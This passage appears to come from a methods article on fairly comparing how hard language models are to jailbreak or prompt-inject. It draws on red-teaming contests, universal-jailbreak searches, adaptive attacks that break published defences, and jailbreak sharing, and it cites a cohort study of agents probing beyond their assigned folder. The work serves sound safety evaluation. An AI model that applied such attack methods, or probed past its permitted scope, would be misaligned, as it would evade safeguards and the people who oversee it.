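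Dziemian and colleagues argue that the differences in success rates reflect the models themselves. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and those with more attackers didn't have clearly higher or lower success rates. But similar numbers of attackers don't guarantee similar skill, especially when the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The organisers could still recover a randomised comparison by grouping participants by their default model, whatever they did afterwards. This approach, which medical researchers call an intention-to-treat analysis, would probably be imprecise because so many people switched models or barely took part.

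In a crossover design, each attacker tries both models in random order. In a hypothetical study, 40 attackers get two hours with each model. Nine break both models, 11 break only A, one breaks only B, and 19 break neither, so A's rate is 50% and B's is 25%. The 28 matching results don't indicate which model is harder to break, but 11 of the other 12 attackers broke only A. The 95% interval for the difference is about 10 to 40 percentage points. Two separate groups of 40 attackers with the same percentages would give a wider interval of about 5 to 45 points.

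A crossover's weakness is that attackers remember what they learned on the first model. Randomizing the order balances out general improvement with practice, but not lessons that help in only one direction. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in their contest, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. In a crossover between these two models, people who started with Opus would bring strong attacks to Qwen, while people who started with Qwen would have learned little that works on Opus, so Qwen would look weaker than it is. Comparing only the first sessions avoids this problem but gives a wider interval.

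Automated attackers are easier to handle because a program can start afresh on every model. For their main test, Jain and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders. Every attacker faced every defender five times in each of 21 scenarios, which made 945 battles of up to 15 rounds each. The attackers won 25 of 315 battles against Opus, 30 against GPT-5.4 and 53 against Gemini. All three defenders faced the same attackers in the same scenarios, so these counts need no adjustment for skill or scenario. The difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance.

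### What an expert added in FAR.AI's test

Timm and colleagues also used the same attacks on every model in their search for universal jailbreaks. Besides the 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, they tested 500 that one experienced red-teamer had put together by hand from the same techniques.

| | Random search | Expert-guided | Increase in count | Increase in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
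| Combinations tested | 1,000 | 500 | | |
| Universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | 13-fold | 26-fold |

Timm and colleagues write that the expert found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks, which fits the counts. But the expert's set was only half as large, so a given combination was roughly 20 times as likely to work. This rate doesn't account for the years of experience behind the expert's choices. Much of the advantage seems to have come from using a small set of effective techniques and leaving out weak ones.

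Unequal attacker skill could also badly distort a comparison between these models. If a tester had used only random search on Grok and only the expert's combinations on Gemini, the rates would have been 6.3% and 46.2%. Gemini would have looked about seven times as easy to break, although Grok was easier to break under both kinds of search.

The size of Gemini's advantage depends on who is attacking. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini under random search, but only 1.7 times as many with expert guidance. Part of the reason is that a rate can't exceed 100%, so once 46% of the combinations work on Gemini, Grok's rate can be at most 2.2 times as high. The ratio of their odds (successes divided by failures) barely changes, with Grok's odds 3.7 times Gemini's under random search and 3.9 times with the expert. A tester who wants one ratio for attackers of all skill levels may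 therefore do better to compare odds when success is common.

A failure to find jailbreaks is also more informative when the attacker is skilled. Neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By a common rule of thumb, zero successes in *n* independent tries put the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 3/*n*, which is 0.3% for the random search and 0.6% for the expert. The expert's result is much stronger evidence despite its higher limit, because Gemini's rate was 77 times the limit with the expert and only 6 times the limit under random search. However, the expert's combinations resemble one another, so 500 of them provide less evidence than 500 independent tries would.

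### Stratify and standardise

When attackers have already chosen their own targets, the tester has to adjust the results afterwards. The methods for this come from epidemiology and apply to jailbreak rates by analogy. The simplest is stratification, which compares the models separately at each level of skill. For A and B, this gives rate ratios of 0.40 for novices and 0.24 for experts. Both are fair comparisons if the novices who attacked A were like those who attacked B, and likewise for the experts. With only 23 violations by novices, the difference between the two ratios could be due to chance.

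Direct standardisation combines the strata into one figure by applying each model's rates to the same mix of attackers. If a buyer expects novices to make 80% of attempts, the standardised rates are

A: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 per 1,000 attempts

B: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 per 1,000 attempts.

The adjustment lowers the rate ratio from 0.50 to 0.31, with a 95% interval of about 0.19 to 0.52. Experts account for more than half of A's standardised rate (10 of the 18), even though they made only 500 attempts on A. If no experts had attacked A, standardisation would have required guessing their rate.

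The same calculation works for types of request. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, three models couldn't process images, so they skipped the eight scenarios in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 16.2% of the time in those scenarios, compared with 8.5% overall. Comparing that 8.5% with the overall rate of a model that skipped those scenarios makes Gemini look too vulnerable by comparison. On the remaining scenarios, Gemini would still be the easiest model to break, but by a much smaller margin.

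Indirect standardisation is useful when some strata are too small to give a reliable rate. It takes rates from a reference group and calculates how many violations a model would have had at those rates, given the attackers it actually faced. With A as the reference, B's attackers would have produced

2,000 × 0.010 + 6,000 × 0.050 = 320 violations.

They actually produced 80, so the ratio is 0.25. The calculation uses B's total number of violations rather than its rates for novices and experts, so small strata are less of a problem.

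Ranking several models by indirect standardisation is risky, because each model's ratio depends on its own mix of attackers. For example, suppose two models both have 16 violations per 1,000 novice attempts and 30 per 1,000 expert attempts, and the reference group has rates of 8 and 30. With A's mix of attackers, the first model would have 39 violations against an expected 27, a ratio of 1.44. With B's mix, the second would have 212 against an expected 196, a ratio of 1.08. The first model would look a third worse even though both have the same rates.

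### When the choice of standard decides the ranking

B has a lower rate than A in both groups, so it beats A with any mix of attackers. The choice of standard only changes the ratio, which stays between 0.24 and 0.40. But if one model is better against novices and the other against experts, the ranking can depend on the standard. For example, C has 4 violations per 1,000 novice attempts and 60 per 1,000 expert attempts, while D has 12 and 28.

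| Experts' share of attempts | C, violations per 1,000 | D, violations per 1,000 | Easier to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6 | 13.6 | D |
| 20% | 15.2 | 15.2 | Equal |
| 50% | 32.0 | 20.0 | C |

A consumer app that mostly attracts curious beginners would be safer with C, while a service that professional criminals target would be safer with D. A tester who chooses the mix after seeing the results can decide which model looks safer, so the written estimand should specify the mix in advance.

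Jain and colleagues found a similar reversal between types of task. In one scenario, the agent had to keep a password secret, and in another it had to ignore a forged claim of authority. After noticing large gaps in the main test, they ran 60 new battles per defender in each scenario. In the password scenario, attackers won 30 battles against Opus and 3 against Gemini. In the forgery scenario, attackers won none against Opus and 26 against Gemini. If two-thirds of the attacks a company faces are of the password kind, the standardised rates are 33% for Opus and 18% for Gemini. If one-third are, the rates are 17% for Opus and 31% for Gemini.

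With such a reversal, it is better to report the rate for each type of attack and let readers apply their own mix. An average over all 21 scenarios ranks Opus ahead of Gemini, but it weights every scenario equally, and few companies would face that mix.

### Regression with an offset

Stratification becomes unworkable when there are many things to adjust for. Three levels of skill, five types of request and four languages already make 60 strata, many of them probably empty. A count regression shares information between strata by assuming a pattern. For A and B, the usual version, called Poisson regression, would be

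log(expected violations) = log(attempts) + *a* + *b* × (1 if model B) + *c* × (1 if expert).

The regression estimates *a*, *b* and *c*. The coefficient of log(attempts), which is called an offset, is fixed at 1, so the expected number of violations is proportional to the number of attempts. The adjusted rate ratio between the models is e^*b*.

Fitting this regression to the example gives a ratio of 0.27, with a 95% interval from about 0.18 to 0.41. The regression assumes the ratio is the same for novices and experts, so its estimate falls between the novices' 0.40 and the experts' 0.24. It is closer to the experts' ratio because they produced 97 of the 120 violations. Direct standardisation gave 0.31 because it used the buyer's mix instead. If the ratio varies with skill, the tester should add a term that lets it vary, then standardise the regression's predictions to the buyer's mix.

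Like any rate per attempt, the regression assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of success doesn't change as attempts accumulate. This assumption is risky if attackers were allowed more attempts on some models than on others. Splitting the attempts into early and late periods, and giving each period its own term in the regression, would remove much of this risk.

Researchers have already used similar regressions to study AI agents. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) followed 200 agents built on nine models, as epidemiologists follow patients, to see whether agents that opened unnecessary files were more likely to later explore beyond their assigned folder, which they called probing. All agents received the same 18 tasks, and a logistic regression adjusted for the underlying model, the task and how far into the task the agent was. The odds of probing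 were about twice as high after an agent had opened an unnecessary file (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). Jiang and Colditz point out that adjustment accounts only for measured factors.

### How to measure skill

Asking attackers about their experience is easy but gives only a crude measure of skill. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had applicants for an early test of Anthropic's classifiers describe themselves as newcomers, part-time hobbyists or full-time bug-bounty hunters. Applicants may exaggerate to get in, and two hobbyists can differ greatly in skill.

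Past success is a better guide to an attacker's skill, although several attackers can reach the maximum count. One attacker in a 2025 contest made 924 different breaks and tied for first place, but Gray Swan broke the tie by speed, which put this attacker fourth. A record also depends on who or what scored it. *RedTWIZ* (2025), an account of one automated attacker, reports that a code-scanning tool credited most of its successes in a tournament. Human annotators credited the attacker with no successes against one of the five defending models.

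The record must come from before the test, or from a model outside the comparison. In the example, experts succeeded on 5% of attempts on A and 1.2% on B. If a tester judged skill by those results, A's attackers would seem four times as skilled as B's, and adjusting for this would erase a real difference between the models. Adjusting for anything else the model can affect during the test, such as how long an attacker keeps trying, can cause the same problem.

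A short qualifying round on a third model would give every attacker a comparable score. If that isn't possible, paired contests can put attackers and models on one scale. *RedTeam Arena* ranked its players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If an attacker has rating *R* and a model has rating *M*, the predicted chance that the attacker wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*M* − *R*)/400)),

so an attacker rated 200 points above the model should win about 76% of the time. Estimating both sets of ratings together adjusts each model for the strength of its attackers, even if no two models faced the same people. It works only if enough attackers have tried several models to link the results. A single rating per model also can't represent a reversal like the one between Opus and Gemini.

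For automated attackers, general ability is a reasonable stand-in for skill. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested over 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The attackers' average success rates rose with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Success fell quickly once the target's score was higher than the attacker's. A weak attacker may therefore fail against two capable models even if a stronger attacker would succeed much more often against one than the other.

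No single score captures everything about an attacker. Jain and colleagues counted the different inputs that succeeded against each defender. Against Gemini, the best attacker found 24, and all three attackers together found 53 in three times as many battles. The other two therefore found 29 inputs that the best attacker had missed.

### Many attempts by one attacker

The intervals so far treat attempts as independent, but attempts by the same person tend to succeed or fail together. One attacker may reuse a working method hundreds of times, while another keeps trying one that doesn't work. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, one participant contributed 63 successful attacks that were small variations on the same template.

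Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. If each attacker makes *m* attempts, it is

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is 0 if attempts by the same person are no more alike than attempts by different people, and 1 if they always have the same result. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative. The interval widens by the square root of the design effect.

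Even a small correlation matters when each attacker makes many attempts. If 40 people made the 2,000 attempts on A and another 40 made the 8,000 on B, each attacker made 50 attempts on A or 200 on B. The interval for the unadjusted rate ratio of 0.50 depends on ρ as follows:

| ρ | Design effect for A | Design effect for B | 95% interval for the rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.34–0.73 |
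| 0.01 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.29–0.85 |
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 11.0 | 0.20–1.26 |

With a correlation of 0.05, the data no longer show which model has the lower rate. In a crossover, a skilled attacker raises the rates of both models, which removes part of this problem.

Published intervals can be much too narrow for this reason. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% in scenarios where agents use software tools, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow requires about 90,000 independent attempts. If the 50 most active people made 88% of those attempts in equal shares, a correlation of just 0.01 would produce a design effect of about 15, and the interval should run from roughly 4.3% to 5.4%. The contest's largest differences between models would still be clear with intervals this wide, but some smaller ones might not be.

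Probing was heavily clustered in the cohort of agents that Jiang and Colditz followed. It occurred in 641 of 3,600 tasks (18%), and 72 of the 200 agents did all of it. If every task had carried the same independent risk, about 97% of agents would have probed at least once, instead of 36%. Treating the tasks as independent gives an interval of 16.6% to 19.1% for the share of tasks with probing, while treating each agent as one unit gives an interval at least as wide as 14.5% to 21.1%.

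Jiang and Colditz handled this by clustering standard errors by agent, which allows for any correlation among one agent's results. They also used a bootstrap, which redraws whole agents at random and repeats the calculation 1,000 times. A tester can do the same with attackers, but both methods become unreliable with only a handful of attackers.

Attempts can also cluster by method. Timm and colleagues measured the overlap between two jailbreaks as the share of techniques they had in common, and used it to discount near-duplicates when estimating the cost of a first jailbreak. If *n* equally reliable jailbreaks all overlap by the same amount ρ, their formula reduces to *n* divided by the design effect. Ten such jailbreaks that overlap by half therefore count as 1.8.

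Recruiting more attackers usually helps more than asking for more attempts. With 40 attackers and a correlation of 0.05, the results are worth at most 40/0.05 = 800 independent attempts, however many each person makes. FAR.AI's expert-guided results are the extreme case, because all 500 combinations came from one red-teamer. They measure that person's success against each model quite precisely, but a second expert might have done much better or worse.

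## Compare models when attackers learn and share methods

Attackers learn from a model's responses and from each other, and a method that took weeks to find may take seconds to copy. Clustering results by attacker doesn't account for this sharing, because it still assumes that one attacker's success has no effect on another's. A rate per attempt is stable only if doubling the exposure roughly doubles the violations, which is no longer true when attackers learn.

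### Three ways attackers adapt

An attacker can adapt within a conversation by reading each reply before writing the next message. *MT-JailBench* tests each attack with limits of 50 and 10 interactions, and concludes that for some attacks the success rate partly measures how much searching the tester allowed. One 50-turn conversation is therefore not the same exposure as ten five-turn conversations. Violations may still grow in proportion to the number of conversations, as long as attackers don't use what they learned in earlier ones.

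Attackers usually learn from earlier attempts. In the battles that Jain and colleagues ran, the attacker remembered earlier rounds, but the defending model did not. Attackers succeeded in the first round 0% to 1% of the time, and won 8% to 17% of battles against the three main defenders over up to 15 rounds. Learning may explain only part of that increase, because 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success 14% of the time. A tester could measure how much learning adds by running the same attacker again without showing it the model's responses.

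When attackers learn this way, doubling the attempts per person may produce more or less than twice as many violations. Doubling the number of people should still double the number who succeed, provided they work alone.

When attackers share methods, the fraction who have a working one depends on how many attackers there are. Suppose 50 attackers each have a 2% chance of finding a working method. If they work alone, about one of them succeeds. If they share everything, there is a 64% chance that at least one finds a method, and then all 50 have it. With 500 attackers who share, a discovery is practically certain. The expected fraction of attackers with a working method goes from 2% to 64% to nearly 100%, although neither the model nor anyone's skill has changed.

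Sharing had a smaller effect in the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, though they grew faster for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 when participants found templates that worked in many scenarios. One template eventually succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. But the organisers had removed exact repeats of an attack on the same model and scenario, which excludes the simplest form of reuse. The steady growth is therefore only weak evidence that learning doesn't matter.

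### Dependent happenings

Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem in infectious disease. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* traces it to Ronald Ross, who in 1916 distinguished "dependent happenings", whose frequency depends on how many people are already affected, from other events. Influenza is a dependent happening because each case exposes other people, while a broken hip is not. *Environmental Determinants of Infectious Disease* notes that traditional epidemiological analysis assumes independent outcomes, an assumption that infectious disease violates.

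By analogy, a jailbreak that attackers can copy is a dependent happening. This affects any contest that tests several models at once. Attacks that break Claude Opus 4.5 often work on other models too, so adding Opus to a contest could raise the success rate against Qwen3 VL even though Qwen hasn't changed.

Vaccine researchers separate such effects by comparing whole populations. *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* describes one population in which some people are vaccinated and another in which nobody is. Comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people in the first population gives the direct effect. Comparing unvaccinated people across the two populations gives the indirect effect, which arises because vaccination also reduces transmission.

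A tester could borrow this design by splitting attackers into several groups that have no contact with each other and giving each group one model. Members of a group could share methods freely. The group is then the independent unit, so 200 attackers in four groups provide only four observations of how fast a community breaks a model.

Payment can also discourage sharing, as in the human red-teaming test in *IH-Challenge* (2026). For each system and task type, the bounty grew by $30 per assigned worker, and the successful workers split it. With 17 workers, a sole winner would receive $510, but a winner who helped one colleague win would receive $255.

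Jailbreaks spread differently from diseases in several ways, so a standard model of disease transmission would need major changes to predict their spread. Attackers, unlike viruses, choose their targets, so news of a working method may draw more of them to the vulnerable model. Developers can patch a hosted model for every user at once, which a vaccination campaign can't do for a population. Attackers can also keep a method to themselves. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of that year's jailbreak prompts, reports that some Discord users asked others not to post prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Prompts reached websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

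### Search cost and reuse success

Suppose an attacker fails 999 times against model E, succeeds on the 1,000th attempt, and then reuses the method with a 95% success rate. The violation rate over the first 1,000 attempts is 0.1%. After another 10,000 attempts, the total is 1 + 9,500 = 9,501 violations in 11,000 attempts, a rate of about 86%. Against model F, the attacker finds a successful method after only 100 attempts, but it works just 20% of the time.

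| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to find a method | 1,000 | 100 |
| Success rate on reuse | 95% | 20% |
| Violation rate over the first 1,000 attempts | 0.1% | 18% |
| Violation rate over the first 11,000 attempts | 86% | 20% |

F looks about 180 times as easy to break as E after 1,000 attempts, but less than a quarter as easy after 11,000. The attacker's chance of success changed abruptly when they found the method, so neither average describes that chance before or after the discovery.

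The tester should report two figures instead. The first is search effort, which is the total number of attempts spent looking for a method, including failed searches, divided by the number of methods found. The second is reuse success, which is the share of new goals on which a method works once it has been found. E is better against an attacker who has to start without a method, while F is better once working methods for both models are public.

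The two figures also differ in precision. Ten thousand independent reuses would measure E's 95% success rate to within half a percentage point. But the estimate of E's average search length comes from one discovery. Even if every attempt has the same chance of success, one success on the 1,000th attempt is compatible with an average search of about 270 to 40,000 attempts. Twenty discoveries by attackers working separately would narrow the interval to between 0.7 and 1.6 times the estimate.

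Published comparisons sometimes set the time needed to find a new jailbreak against the time needed to reuse a known weakness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert at the institute used a publicly known weakness to break one model's safeguards in 10 minutes, but took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, to develop a new universal jailbreak for the other. The 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering the weakness, so the comparison shows how long the expert needed at the time of the test, but not how much harder the second model would be to break from scratch.

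Rankings by search and by reuse can differ in real data too. In the contest, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate per attempt, at 8.5%. Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Of these, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL and 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, but only 45% worked on Gemini. Opus 4.5 was the hardest to break on both measures, at 0.5% per attempt in the contest and 2.5% in the rerun. The contest rate reflects reuse as well as search, since participants also reused methods during the contest.

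### How patching changes the result

A patch can block a known jailbreak method without making a new one harder to find. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) compared versions of GPT-3.5 from March, June and November 2023. Fixed, hand-written jailbreaks became less successful with the updates, but an automated attack that wrote new prompts for each version kept succeeding more than 80% of the time. A tester using only the hand-written prompts would have seen a large improvement in safety.

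Patching speed can also largely determine the rate per attempt. If E's developer had blocked the method after 100 reuses, there would have been about 96 violations in 1,100 attempts, or 9% instead of 86%. That would benefit the public, but the improvement would come from monitoring and quick repairs, since the model would have taken just as long to break.

Some methods still work after a change of model. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked on the new model without modification. Anyone who already had it needed almost no effort to find a working attack. UK AISI points out that developers can't patch copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

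Two models tested at different times also face different attackers. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) simulates this with novices who choose the most popular jailbreaks and experienced users who choose those gaining attention. The mix of attacks then changes from day to day even if the users stay the same. Standardising by skill wouldn't fix this, because a novice using this month's popular jailbreak may do better than an expert did last year.

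### What adaptive tests have found

A fixed test sends the same stored attacks to every model, while an adaptive test lets the attacker change them in response to the model or its defences. Gray Swan's benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse are close to the fixed type, since they use attacks from public contests and report the chance that a single attempt succeeds. On the chemical benchmark in November 2026, Gray Swan reported 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are closer to measuring how often existing attacks work when reused than how much effort it takes to find new ones.

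*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models against a fixed set of known single-message attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, yet three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Those models may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused whatever request it contained. A model that does this would do well on known attacks but might do badly on one with an unfamiliar form.

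Defences that look strong on fixed tests have often failed against adaptive attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They used automated search, attackers trained by reinforcement learning, and a contest with over 500 people. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The attack success rate rose from about 1% on a fixed test to over 95% for two prompt-based defences, and from 2% to 96% for a defence that relied on extra training. Attacks on Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence, succeeded every time.

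Those results are strong evidence that the original tests were too weak, but we can't use them to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues say their rates aren't necessarily comparable across defences, because the benchmarks differed. They also gave attackers generous computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it took. The reinforcement-learning attacker ran 32 sessions of five rounds for each sample, so some of the gap between fixed and adaptive results probably comes from the adaptive attackers having more attempts.

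A defence that eventually fails may still slow attackers down. On one contest task, adding a defence called MELON lowered the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in its thinking mode, from 11.1% to 0.4%. But on five of six models, the share was higher with a filter called PromptGuard than without it, and the filter is unlikely to have caused that. The contest paid for the shortest successful attack, so participants had a reason to keep refining attacks that already worked. Each refinement counted as a new submission, so the share mixes reuse of known attacks with the search for new ones.

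*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap. Few attacks succeeded against the best defences on fixed tests, but adaptive attacks on those defences succeeded in up to 50.0% of cases. The fixed test covered 420 cases and the adaptive test only 40 vulnerable ones. If those 40 came from the 420, the adaptive successes could amount to as little as 5% of all cases, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

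Improvements on fixed tests can also partly carry over. *IH-Challenge* describes extra training that taught GPT-5-Mini to follow higher-priority instructions when a user tries to override them. On a fixed prompt-injection test, resistance rose from 44% to 100%. The researchers then had 127 paid red-teamers refine their attacks against three systems:

| System | Attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
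|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| With extra training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| With extra training and a monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The extra training clearly helped, though not as much as the 100% result on the fixed test suggests. The share of tasks broken fell by two-thirds, even though people tried about 60% harder against the retrained model. The monitor, which checks each response before release, did little for the retrained model on fixed tests, but it considerably slowed an automated attacker that trained against the system. A developer relying on fixed tests might therefore have left it out. In the human test, the monitor's apparent benefit could be due to chance.

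### Designing a fair adaptive test

Each model should have its own search budget, set per attacker and the same for both models. If people learn as they go, a thousand attempts by one person is a different test from ten attempts by each of 100 people. He et al. point out that using the same dataset and judge does not equalise the resources attackers use. The tester should also use new attackers, or reset automated ones, for each model, and decide in advance whether attackers may consult published jailbreaks.

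Attackers should then tune their methods to each model separately. FAR.AI ran the same combinations of known techniques on every model, which tests those techniques fairly but leaves out adaptation. Replaying attacks developed against one model favors the others. In the rerun by Dziemian and colleagues, for example, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model may well be more robust, but some of the stored attacks had already succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none had been developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

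Testers should report the best attack's result alongside the average, since the average depends on which attacks they included. But the attack that scores best in a test usually looks more effective than it is. Suppose a tester tries 100 methods on 20 goals, and every method really works half the time. The luckiest method will succeed on about 77% of the goals. If the tester tries only 10 of these methods on a second, identical model, the luckiest will succeed on about 67%.

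Testing on fresh goals removes this bias. The tester chooses the best method on one set of goals, stops changing it, and measures its success on a set not used for tuning. In the example, the measured success rate would be about 50% for both models. The fresh goals should come from the same population as the tuning goals, and the attacker must not get feedback on them before the final run.

Finally, the tester should record the date of each test and the versions of the model, classifiers and other safeguards. Alternating between models is better than finishing one before starting the next, because the attacks on both can then draw on the same public knowledge. If the developer patches the model or its safeguards partway through, the tester should treat later attempts as a test of a new version. Such patches happen in ordinary testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers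 lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT chatbot in about six hours. The team shares such results with the companies, which try to fix the problems.

### Can anyone repeat an adaptive test?

Adaptive tests are hard to reproduce. A second team will have different people, and the first team can't forget what it learned. The provider may have changed the model by then, and publishing the successful attacks would help criminals. A fixed test is cheaper and gives all developers the same target. Developers can also use it to check whether a new release has brought back an old weakness.

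Fixed tests have some of the same problems. Maple and colleagues keep their attacks private, partly so that developers can't fit their models to them, and allow only controlled outside review. Publishing the attacks would make the test easier to repeat but soon less informative. A fixed test also measures only resistance to attacks that somebody already knew about, however precisely it is repeated.

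Automated attackers make adaptive tests more repeatable. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes working versions of 30 published attacks, eight of them rebuilt from the text of a paper alone, and fixes the random seeds where possible. Another team can rerun an automated attack with the same budget, even if it produces different prompts each time. Several runs per model would show how much the result varies by chance. Human contests will remain less repeatable, but they are hard to replace. On a subset of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues tested, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded on every scenario. The humans had an advantage because there were many of them, but a test with only the automated search would still have missed almost a third of the weaknesses.

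*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, argues for testing with both attacks held back from training and new adaptive attacks made after a defence is in place. Using both also seems right for comparing models. If a model resists more of the held-back attacks but takes no more effort to break with new ones, its developer has probably blocked particular methods without making the model much more robust.

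## Interpret violation rates from deployed models

In a test, every conversation contains an attack. In real use almost none do, so a violation rate depends on how often people attack the model as well as on how well it resists them. If violations happen only during attacks, then

violations per conversation = share of conversations that are attacks × share of those attacks that succeed.

In a hypothetical comparison of two models, G and H, one in 10,000 of G's conversations is an attack, and 20% of those attacks succeed. One in 1,000 of H's conversations is an attack, and 4% of those attacks succeed.

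| | Model G | Model H | H divided by G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in a month | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1.0 |
| Attack conversations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Violations | 200 | 400 | 2.0 |
| Violations per 100,000 conversations | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Share of attack conversations that succeed | 20% | 4% | 0.2 |

H's violation rate is twice G's (4 versus 2 per 100,000), but attack conversations succeed against H only a fifth as often (4% versus 20%). An outsider who knew only the violation rates could not tell which model resists attacks better. Even the success rates per attack conversation are not equivalent to test results, because H's attackers may be less skilled than G's.

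Real logs also contain violations that nobody tried to cause, such as harassing text in reply to an innocent message. If one in 100,000 ordinary conversations has such a violation, the rates become 3 and 5 per 100,000, and H's rate is only 1.7 times G's.

### Conversations, users, user-weeks and detected attacks

Suppose each service has 2 million users that month. Together they make up 5 million user-weeks, where a user-week is one user active in one week. G's 200 violations come from 160 users in 180 user-weeks. H's 400 come from 80 persistent users in 240 user-weeks.

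| Denominator | Model G | Model H | H divided by G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2 per 100,000 | 4 per 100,000 | 2.0 |
| Users with a violation | 8 per 100,000 | 4 per 100,000 | 0.5 |
| User-weeks with a violation | 3.6 per 100,000 | 4.8 per 100,000 | 1.3 |

Users are the right denominator for a team that wants to know how many accounts to investigate. But one person may open several accounts, and the share of users with a violation grows as the measurement period gets longer. User-weeks fix the period and are the closest of the three to person-time. However, someone who sends one message in a week still counts as much as someone who sends a thousand.

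More harmless use lowers all three rates. If G's developer launches a free version that attracts another 10 million harmless conversations, G's rate per conversation falls from 2 to 1 per 100,000, even though the number of violations is still 200.

Dividing by detected attacks avoids the dilution but makes the result depend on the detector. Suppose G's detector finds all 1,000 attacks and also flags 4,000 harmless conversations. G's apparent success rate is then 200 in 5,000, or 4%, the same as H's. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and can also hinder harmless users. If a developer counted every blocked request as a failed attack, a stricter filter would lower the apparent success rate even if just as many attacks got through.

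### First violations and repeat violations

The same weekly violation rate in a usage log can have very different causes. Suppose 100 users have a violation each week for ten weeks. If they are the same 100 people each time, banning them would solve most of the problem. If they are 100 new people each week, 1,000 people have had a violation, and a jailbreak is probably spreading. The prevalence, or weekly share of users with a violation, is the same in both cases. The incidence counts only first violations among users who haven't had one before, so after the first week it drops to zero in the first case but not in the second.

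Measuring incidence requires following the same users over time. Jiang and Colditz did this with AI agents in the cohort study described earlier. They enrolled each agent at the start of its "work life" and measured time in completed tasks, because some models work faster than others. The share of tasks in which agents probed beyond their assigned folder stayed between 17% and 19%. The 72 agents that probed did so in an average of about nine of their 18 tasks, so the steady rate came largely from the same agents repeating the behaviour.

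Opening unnecessary files, which the study calls curiosity, fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the later twelve. Jiang and Colditz estimate that eliminating curiosity would prevent about 25% of probing (95% interval 5% to 38%) if the link between the two is causal. On that estimate, the observed fall would have reduced probing by only about a tenth, which may be too little to detect in a study of this size.

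A second cohort of 106 agents did 20 data-analysis tasks each and gave a wrong or missing answer in 631 of 2,120 tasks (30%). Agents that had checked their data more often in earlier tasks did better on the next one. The odds ratio for a wrong or missing answer was 0.82 per standard deviation of checking (95% interval 0.67 to 0.98). When two agents built on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs.

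Neither cohort involved jailbreaks or real users, but a developer could similarly enrol new accounts as they open and follow each one until its first violation, its closure or the end of the study. The developer could then calculate the rate of first violations per user-week and compare accounts of the same age on two models.

### When attackers move between models

A developer's log covers only the people who use its product. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) likens studying AI's health effects with such data to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. The log also stops recording jailbreak attempts by attackers who leave for a competitor.

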